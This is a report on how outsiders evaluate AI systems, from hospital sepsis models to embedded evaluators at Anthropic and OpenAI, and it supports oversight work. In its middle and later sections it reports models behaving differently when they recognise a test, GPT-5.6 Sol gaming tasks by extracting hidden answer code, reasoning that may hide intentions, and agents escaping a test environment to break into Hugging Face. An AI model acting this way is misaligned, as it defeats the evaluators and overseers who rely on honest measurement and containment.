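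- **A way out.** If the model misses the agreed thresholds, the buyer can stop paying for it and switch it off without losing the rest of the software.

A vendor may charge more for these terms or refuse them, particularly if the buyer is a small hospital that cannot easily change its record system. Several small buyers could negotiate together. A buyer also needs a budget for testing in order to use a right to test.

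Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports Singh's view that Epic's own models should be examined more closely because the company also controls which other developers' models can run in its software. Epic's dual role also gives customers a reason to avoid a quarrel with the company.

### The buyer's own reasons not to find fault

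A buyer has to live with a bad model, but after the purchase a bad test result also embarrasses whoever chose it. A hospital may have spent months training staff to use the model, and if it removed the model, it would have to explain why it had been using it. Patients, who had no say in the purchase, would suffer most from a missed case of sepsis.

Spreading responsibility for evaluation does not necessarily help. Chang and colleagues found that 74 per cent of hospitals using predictive AI held more than one person or group accountable for evaluating it. In 60 per cent, these included department heads, some of whom had presumably asked for the model. A hospital should name one person, other than the buyer, who can switch the model off.

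Testing before the final payment also helps, because the buyer can still save money by rejecting the model. The Michigan researchers published an unfavourable result about a product their hospital was already using, but academics can gain credit for such a finding. A purchasing manager who reports the same thing may gain nothing and face awkward questions.

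## What evaluators can conclude from limited access, time and computing power

Unlike a hospital testing a sepsis model, an evaluator of a new frontier model has few past outcomes to check, because the worst harms are rare or have never happened. The evaluator also usually has to finish before the release date, and so relies on tests of the model and whatever the developer chooses to disclose.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outsiders get too little access. As far as the public knew at the time, outside audits of the leading private models had mostly consisted of sending inputs and reading outputs. They argued that such audits miss serious faults, and that nobody can interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had. Later work has qualified the argument more than contradicted it. How much access an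 evaluator needs depends heavily on the claim being tested.

### Black-box queries

Black-box access is enough to show that a model can fail. If a developer claims that its chatbot never helps with nerve agents, one transcript in which it does so refutes the claim. Queries are also well suited to testing claims about averages, such as the claim that a model treats two groups of users alike. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It lists among its advantages that the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice and that the same tests work whatever the model's internal design.

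Evaluators cannot rule out a failure by querying a system, because they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. They pick the ones they think relevant, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that this misses jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). Some successful jailbreaks look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to type.

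An evaluator who gets a refusal cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the request. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

### How much a run of clean tests proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of its uses, and an evaluator runs n independent tests. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p) to the power of n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound, the highest failure rate at which the evaluator would still see no failures one time in 20. For small p, this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

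After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000, so the model could still fail 1,000 times in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the evaluator would need 3 million tests without a failure.

The tests also have to be independent. If the evaluator wrote 100 scenarios and reworded each one 30 times, and the wording never affected the result, the 3,000 tests give only as much information as 100, and the bound is 3 per cent.

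Two further assumptions matter more. One is that the tests resemble real use. Suppose one request in 1,000 is in a language that the evaluator did not test, and the model fails on half of those requests. That makes 500 failures in a million uses, and no number of clean tests in English would reveal them. Attackers make the problem worse because they look for inputs that fail and share the ones they find. An evaluator can deliberately test the most dangerous requests, but the bound then applies to those requests and not to ordinary use. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test or think an AI company's employee is asking, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

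The bound also assumes that the developer releases the version the evaluator tested. If the developer later retrains the model or replaces a filter, the bound no longer applies. The Federal Reserve had a similar problem when late changes meant that validation reports described models no longer in use.

### Versions without safeguards

If a released model does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, it may lack the knowledge or be refusing to share it. Some developers let evaluators switch off the filters or give them a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) still counts this as black-box access, since the evaluator sees only outputs.

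Testing a version of a model without safeguards can support the claim that the model is too weak to do a certain kind of harm. This is more reassuring than a claim about safeguards, because it holds even if someone gets past them. But it depends on how hard the evaluator tried, since a model that fails may succeed with better instructions, more tools or more attempts. A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, mentions tests in June 2026 in which Britain's AI Security Institute found that frontier models' scores changed with the computing budget. A criminal group or a government with a larger computing budget than the evaluator might therefore get the same model to do more.

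To judge a system's safeguards, an evaluator needs the version that customers will use, not one with the safeguards removed, and preferably separate access to its filters. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes several versions of their filters, along with design details and known weaknesses, to help the institutes target their attacks.

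### Visible reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. An evaluator who can read these steps may learn how the model reached its answer, which the answer alone may not show. For example, if a model cheats on a programming test, its answer may look like a success.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Neither finding would have been easy to get from the model's answers alone.

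Evaluators have more difficulty drawing a conclusion when a model's reasoning contains nothing suspicious. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models' explanations of their decisions tended not to match how they had reached them. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports Apollo Research's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Evaluators cannot tell from the reasoning alone whether the newer model noticed less often or noticed and did not write it down.

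The value of this evidence also depends on how the developer trained the model. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them. METR (2026) credited OpenAI for not penalising such reasoning when it trained GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can learn whether a developer has avoided this kind of training only from its records or statements.

### White-box access

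An evaluator with white-box access can work with a model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and its gradients, which show how a small change would alter the output. Grey-box access provides part of this, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word.

Even those probabilities can save a great deal of testing. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, the same arithmetic as before shows that an evaluator needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. With the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. But the calculation covers only one exact wording, and a dangerous answer can be worded in many ways.

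Gradients let an evaluator search directly for inputs that make the model fail. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can bring back abilities that the developer tried to suppress. If a serious attempt at fine-tuning does not revive an ability, that is better evidence of its absence than a list of refusals. This evidence is especially relevant if customers can fine-tune the model themselves or download its weights.

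Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. To show that it doesn't, an evaluator limited to queries can only collect conversations in which it did not. An evaluator with access to the chatbot's activations can also train a classifier on them to detect whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the chatbot is less likely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

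But the classifier may not be good enough. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect, and that nobody had worked out how to analyse a large model thoroughly. They also note that attackers found some of the best attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running white-box searches on an openly available model and reusing the results. An evaluator without the weights can therefore get some of the benefits of white-box access.

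Direct comparisons of different levels of access give mixed results. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which researchers hid an objective in a model. A team with the weights and the training data found it, and a team that could only send queries did not. The paper also cites a study in which white-box lie detectors were only slightly better than black-box ones. Most such evidence comes from models with public weights. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on closed models.

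### Training records and internal documents

Some claims are about the developer rather than the model, such as whether test questions leaked into the training data, whether the company's own tests gave worse results than the ones it published, and whether its monitors cover every internal use of the model. An evaluator can't check these claims by querying the model or inspecting its weights. Checking them requires access to records, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access.

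The weakest form of information a developer can give evaluators is an assurance without supporting evidence. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered a longer "assurance checklist", and METR said the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

Anthropic has gone further by letting METR review its risk reports. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might engage in sabotage. To review another report, on the risks of automating AI research, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

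An evaluator with only documents can judge whether the developer's conclusions follow from its evidence, but not whether the evidence is true. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, acknowledges that documents describe what a company intended to build and may not match how the system works. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who claims to have audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

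### An experiment on access, data and computing power

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tried to measure what an auditor gains from access to a model's internals, from queries and from computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out an audit, and repeated the training with different amounts of access, numbers of queries and probe sizes. Probe size stood for the auditor's computing power.

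Finally, they drew lines joining the combinations that gave equally good audits, like contour lines on a map. Where a line slopes, an auditor can make up for having less of one resource by having more of another. Where it runs parallel to a resource's axis, more of that resource does not improve the audit.

In one of three audits, a probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, which could range from 0 to 1, using 1,650 small classifiers that the researchers had trained. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, and a bigger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This small benefit makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs. New York's hiring audits measure a similar gap, and access to the tools' internals would have done little to make up for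 the missing data on applicants' race and sex.

The result was very different when the probe had to catch a dishonest developer, who answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored the probe by its AUC, the measure used for the sepsis models, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With only the model's final prediction, the AUC stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Adding the raw score behind each prediction raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and adding two of the model's three internal layers raised it by another 0.06 and 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

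The last audit was to detect lies by four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The auditor could partly replace access with data, as these average AUCs show:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts almost made up for the missing layer. Further layers added 0.01 or less each, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. These figures are averages, and the Mistral model differed from them in that deeper layers kept helping and more data could fully replace them.

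The lie detectors were much worse at recognising kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model chooses a different answer after a user states a harmful intention, it fell to about 0.5 on two of the models. Training on more transcripts often lowered performance on unseen kinds further, probably because the probes had learned quirks of the training examples. An evaluator with excellent access and a detector that is very accurate on familiar kinds of lies could therefore still miss other kinds.

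A regulator cannot determine from these experiments how much access to require for a frontier model. Two of the three used tiny classifiers, and "computing power" meant the size of the probe, not the resources needed to run thousands of tests on a large model. The contour lines also show the best of 64 runs, which a real auditor could not count on. The experiments can still guide bargaining over access. A developer's offer of more queries instead of internal access is reasonable if the question is average treatment of two groups, but worth very little if the question is whether the developer's answers are genuine.

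### Test conditions in 2025 and 2026

Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. Evaluators have often had less. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and no developer appeared to have allowed more than 20 business days.

With less than about three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Extra access also helps them less, because they have too little time to use it.

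The conditions of METR's evaluations have changed. For GPT-4.5, METR tested a version saved earlier in development. It evaluated GPT-5 under a confidentiality agreement, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, and it worked on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a similar agreement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the models that four developers were using internally. Some of the results are time horizons, meaning the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half of its attempts.

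| Evaluation | What METR had | What it concluded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Earlier checkpoint, one week before release; some of OpenAI's own results | Performance between those of GPT-4o and o1 | METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Visible reasoning; checklist answers | Time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes | Longterm Wiki |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Sensitive information from OpenAI | Low-risk improvement; time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes | METR |
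| Internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | One-month window; raw reasoning; non-public information on how the companies used and monitored AI | AI agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations, but not make them highly robust | METR |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Final checkpoint; a "railfree" version; raw reasoning; answers to a questionnaire | No robust measurement of capabilities | METR |

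Access improved considerably between the first and last of these evaluations, but the last still produced no usable estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40) when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when it discarded them.

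METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but this is a different kind of evidence from an independent measurement, and a reader who saw only the conclusion would not know that METR had relied on it.

Evaluators also have to deal with developers withholding information. Lucas Sato of METR listed what the public version of the GPT-5 report left out, including details of the assurance checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato said the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions. In the assessment of internal models, companies could redact non-public information about themselves or drop out without anyone announcing it.

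Evaluators faced the tightest limits after a real incident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, which three researchers carried out for METR in six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers could examine only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, so they could study records of what the agents had done but not test whether the model would do it again.

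Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught that incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model may do harm inside the company long before release, and much depends on the company's monitoring. Apollo proposes giving evaluators employee-level access, which would help its own business, but that interest doesn't invalidate its point about timing. Even a longer engagement may not be enough. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said in December that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's access during a four-month pilot, possibly preventing a definite finding.

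### Why developers set limits

Developers have real security concerns. Someone with a version of a model that never refuses requests could use it to plan a cyberattack. A list of weaknesses in a filter would help attackers if it leaked. A closed model's word probabilities can reveal its size and parts of its design. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

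Trade secrets can also leak without any document changing hands, since an evaluator who works for several developers may carry ideas from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may pose a greater risk, because AI companies regularly hire each other's staff.

Proposed ways to reduce the risk of theft include letting evaluators run white-box tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or having them work in a secure room at the company. Evaluators could also develop their tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, which also hold secrets worth stealing. But designing an interface that is both flexible and secure was still an open research problem in 2024, and the developer's staff have to build and supervise it.

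Release schedules are a weaker reason to keep tests short. Twenty business days of testing can delay a launch, and the model may change so much in that time that the early tests no longer apply. But a developer can give evaluators a near-final version early and let them repeat the most important tests on the final one. Security does little to justify a short test, because if a developer trusts an evaluator with a model for five days, extending access to twenty probably adds little risk.

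The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments complement internal safety work but do not replace it. It describes developers as engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. It wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", with training data and weights protected. This is a sensible rule against careless sharing, but it leaves the developer to judge what is necessary. That can be a problem for replication because, by the forum's own account, someone repeating a developer's test may need a nearly identical model and complete records of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules.

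Google gave an earlier version of the industry's position in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that the claim is roughly right for measuring average differences between groups but wrong for detecting false answers.

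### Evaluators without the means to take part

Even an established evaluator such as METR depends on developers for computing power as well as access. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Of the 15 model evaluations listed there since 2023, METR did 12 in partnership with a developer. The other three were of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

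Researchers in poorer countries have far fewer resources. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations estimate that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power. Providers charge in dollars, so a fall in the local currency can make a planned test unaffordable. Developers and cloud companies offer free credits but can withdraw them.

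Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. African researchers often supplied data, knowledge of languages and test questions, while institutions elsewhere controlled the computing power and the rules of the evaluation. Researchers who designed a test but did not control the resources to run it had at most partial independence. The sample is small, and less visible projects may have worked differently.

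The same division of labour appeared in three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes, where the institutes that led each test also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran any models. They may have been able to. If not, they could not check whether the next version of a model was better at writing scams in Kiswahili, and they could not rule it out just because an English-speaking evaluator had found no problems.

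## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access to systems, documents and staff comparable to an employee's. By early December both companies had signed agreements with several evaluators. Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to keeping its promise, but it withheld most of the evidence behind the first big assessment from the published report.

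### The September promises

The promises came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, which frightened people well outside the field. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the first in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes at length. Amodei wanted every frontier developer to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, and named METR as an example. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei thought this was the key to verifying any promise to slow down AI development, and compared it to the regulators who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to the arrangement at once, without waiting for its rivals.

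Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched the pledge on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, published a letter with conditions. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the signatories wanted evaluators to have the same systems, data, tools and workspace as a company's internal assessors. They also asked for free access to the board, freedom to publish, protection from retaliation, and several evaluators with different specialities at each company. Members of the forum hoped to do this work themselves, so they stood to benefit from good terms, but most of the conditions would make it harder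 for a company to hide a bad result.

The companies also made a weaker promise to the American government in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's summary, they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Under that wording, a company could comply by bringing in one auditor for a week.

### What Anthropic delivered

Anthropic's first announcement was a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. The company admitted that there were not yet any standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

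In mid-October Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work. Anthropic also named SecureBio, which studies biological risks, as an evaluator and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Under its criteria, evaluators need expertise in frontier models and should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may have trouble meeting the last criterion, depending on how much of Anthropic's $1 billion it receives. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may not want to alarm them about a leading supplier.

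Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) adds that the team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. According to the same report, Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in "narrow" categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

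METR had much less access before the new arrangement. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, METR (2026) had ten business days with the model. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit the summary. On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR had agreed to this review before the new arrangement, on terms that let Anthropic veto the whole text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed this in the review, and said that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that they had not changed any conclusion.

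### What OpenAI delivered

In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, the company named four assessors and gave each a limited job:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it says it will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them under control. It will look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would give it away.
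- **METR** will search OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. The two have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitors.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games its score instead of doing the task.
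- **Goodfire**, a company that analyses models' internals, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

These projects are useful but are not what Altman promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access "is not comparable" to an OpenAI employee's. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves which Transluce employees take part, though it is allowed to screen them only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

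In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they could see what staff were worried about. Apollo can talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask it to approve more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

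The approval rule would lead many employees to keep quiet about a safety test they think was botched. They would have to raise it with Apollo knowing that OpenAI would hear about the conversation, a few weeks after the company dismissed three safety researchers.

Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in August. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. If the logs are outside its permitted access, it needs OpenAI's confirmation, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and how that limits the conclusions. The rule has a fair justification, since people misremember things and a false claim could do real damage. But OpenAI decides both which logs Apollo can see and which statements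 to confirm.

Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they are not allowed to publish any results about such models. These are the models on which the public most needs Transluce's help, because outsiders can partly test released models themselves but have no way to test internal ones. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes directly to that committee. This is better than sending the report only to the managers whose tests are under review, but a committee of OpenAI's parent foundation is still part of the organisation.

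Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord, which is plausible, and did not mention the pledge of 12 September. To Mowshowitz this looks like a retreat, although the pilot could still lead to something better. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.

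Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence. But a firm has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with a host that may one day want to buy it.

The table compares the two companies' arrangements.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
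|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Six METR employees; Accenture; SecureBio | Apollo (six people), Goodfire, METR, Transluce |
| What they can see | METR: roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and open conversations with staff. Accenture and SecureBio: unclear | Selected models, training records, tests and monitoring data, depending on the assessor. No Slack, and limited contact with staff |
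| For how long | Amodei promised "ongoing" access. METR's end date is not public | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks. METR and Goodfire: not public |
| Who pays | METR takes no cash from developers but uses their models free. Accenture: both companies are investing, but the split is unclear | Transluce takes no payment and METR no cash. OpenAI supplies computing power. Apollo and Goodfire: unclear |
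| What they may publish | METR: its conclusions, with redactions, and its opinion of the redactions | Apollo: two reports, with redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce: one report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
| Who can end it | Contract not public; no law obliges Anthropic to continue | Contracts not public; no law obliges OpenAI to continue |

### What the public has learned from the access so far

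METR published the first results of its new access on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

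Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) had drawn this distinction in September, soon after the pledges. Readers of METR's report, for example, learn that capable people looked at confidential material and reached a view, but they cannot check whether the material supports it. This matters more because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement on the evidence that was hardest to interpret. Other evaluators cannot repeat the work either, and Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access.

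Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, although it had the power to veto it, but redacted a great deal from the November review, over which it had no veto. This is probably because METR based the October review on a single internal report, whereas in November it had seen how Anthropic does its research, which rivals would find useful. The deeper an evaluator's access, the more of what it learns will be secret. Assessments of less commercial subjects, such as whether a monitor works, may need fewer redactions.

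Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in but wrote in a personal capacity. Cotra says companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify, so evaluators should produce new evidence rather than check claims. Publishing it lets rival companies copy safety methods that work and lets scientists outside the industry join the debate. It also lets outsiders judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. Cotra accepts that trade secrets will always require some redactions. The November assessment fell well short of this standard, which METR's own staff support.

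The access was still useful. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report differed. METR had read both. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two"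 would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was not false, but it reported an uncertain number in a convenient way, and nobody could have spotted that from the public version alone.

### Whether METR can check Anthropic

SE Gyges thinks none of this could amount to a real check. Gyges gives four main reasons in an essay published in mid-September, before METR's team had started work.

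Gyges thinks the most serious problem is that METR is too close to the people it would examine. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw, and Gyges believes METR would fail the same test. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public.

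METR's funding is another concern. Gyges values its free use of developers' models at millions of dollars. METR is also indirectly linked to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Coefficient Giving's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to Anthropic's president. Coefficient Giving supported the organisation from which METR split off. METR has mostly cut that tie, but it recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but concedes that this is impossible to prove.

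METR is also small, with about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, and Gyges expects METR's staff to know that the company can throw them out if they don't "play nice".

The concerns about money are weaker, or at least easier to fix, because an evaluator has to run a model to test it, and a common fund could pay for that use. METR also has other income. It says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. If that included the RAND grant, the grant made up only about 14 per cent.

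The same $71 million could ease the staffing problem in time. At AVERI's planned cost of about $460,000 per person per year, it would pay for roughly 77 people for two years, if METR could find them. For now, putting six people at each of five frontier developers would take up 30 of METR's 35 employees, and METR also has work to do at OpenAI.

The social ties are harder to dismiss. An evaluator who likes Anthropic's researchers may accept an innocent explanation too quickly without being dishonest. Redactions make this worse, because outsiders cannot see where METR gave the company the benefit of the doubt. But METR's disclosure does not mention anyone who dated or lived with the people they evaluate, and Gyges offers no evidence that friendship softened any particular finding. Gyges also accuses Amodei of a "malicious lie" in comparing METR to a bank regulator. That accusation goes well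 beyond the evidence, since a poor comparison does not prove bad faith.

METR's best defence is its work. In March one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Few people outside the companies have the skill to do this, and a rule against social ties would probably exclude many of them.

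METR is also unusually open about its own weaknesses. It says who could edit or veto each report, and in August it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. This openness lets readers discount a report where they see reason to, which PwC's and Promontory's readers could not do.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a check. METR cannot make Anthropic delay or withdraw a model, and Gyges is right that its only real power is to publish. Publishing did reveal the difference between Anthropic's public and private estimates. So the voluntary arrangement is better than no outside view, unless legislators take it as a reason not to require anything stronger. Transluce similarly says of its own pilot that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of oversight.

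The hardest test of METR's independence would be finding something that could stop a major release, and that has not happened yet. In November, it criticised Anthropic mildly and agreed that the risk was low. Nobody knows what it would publish after such a finding, or whether its team could still work inside the company.

### How far the bank comparison holds

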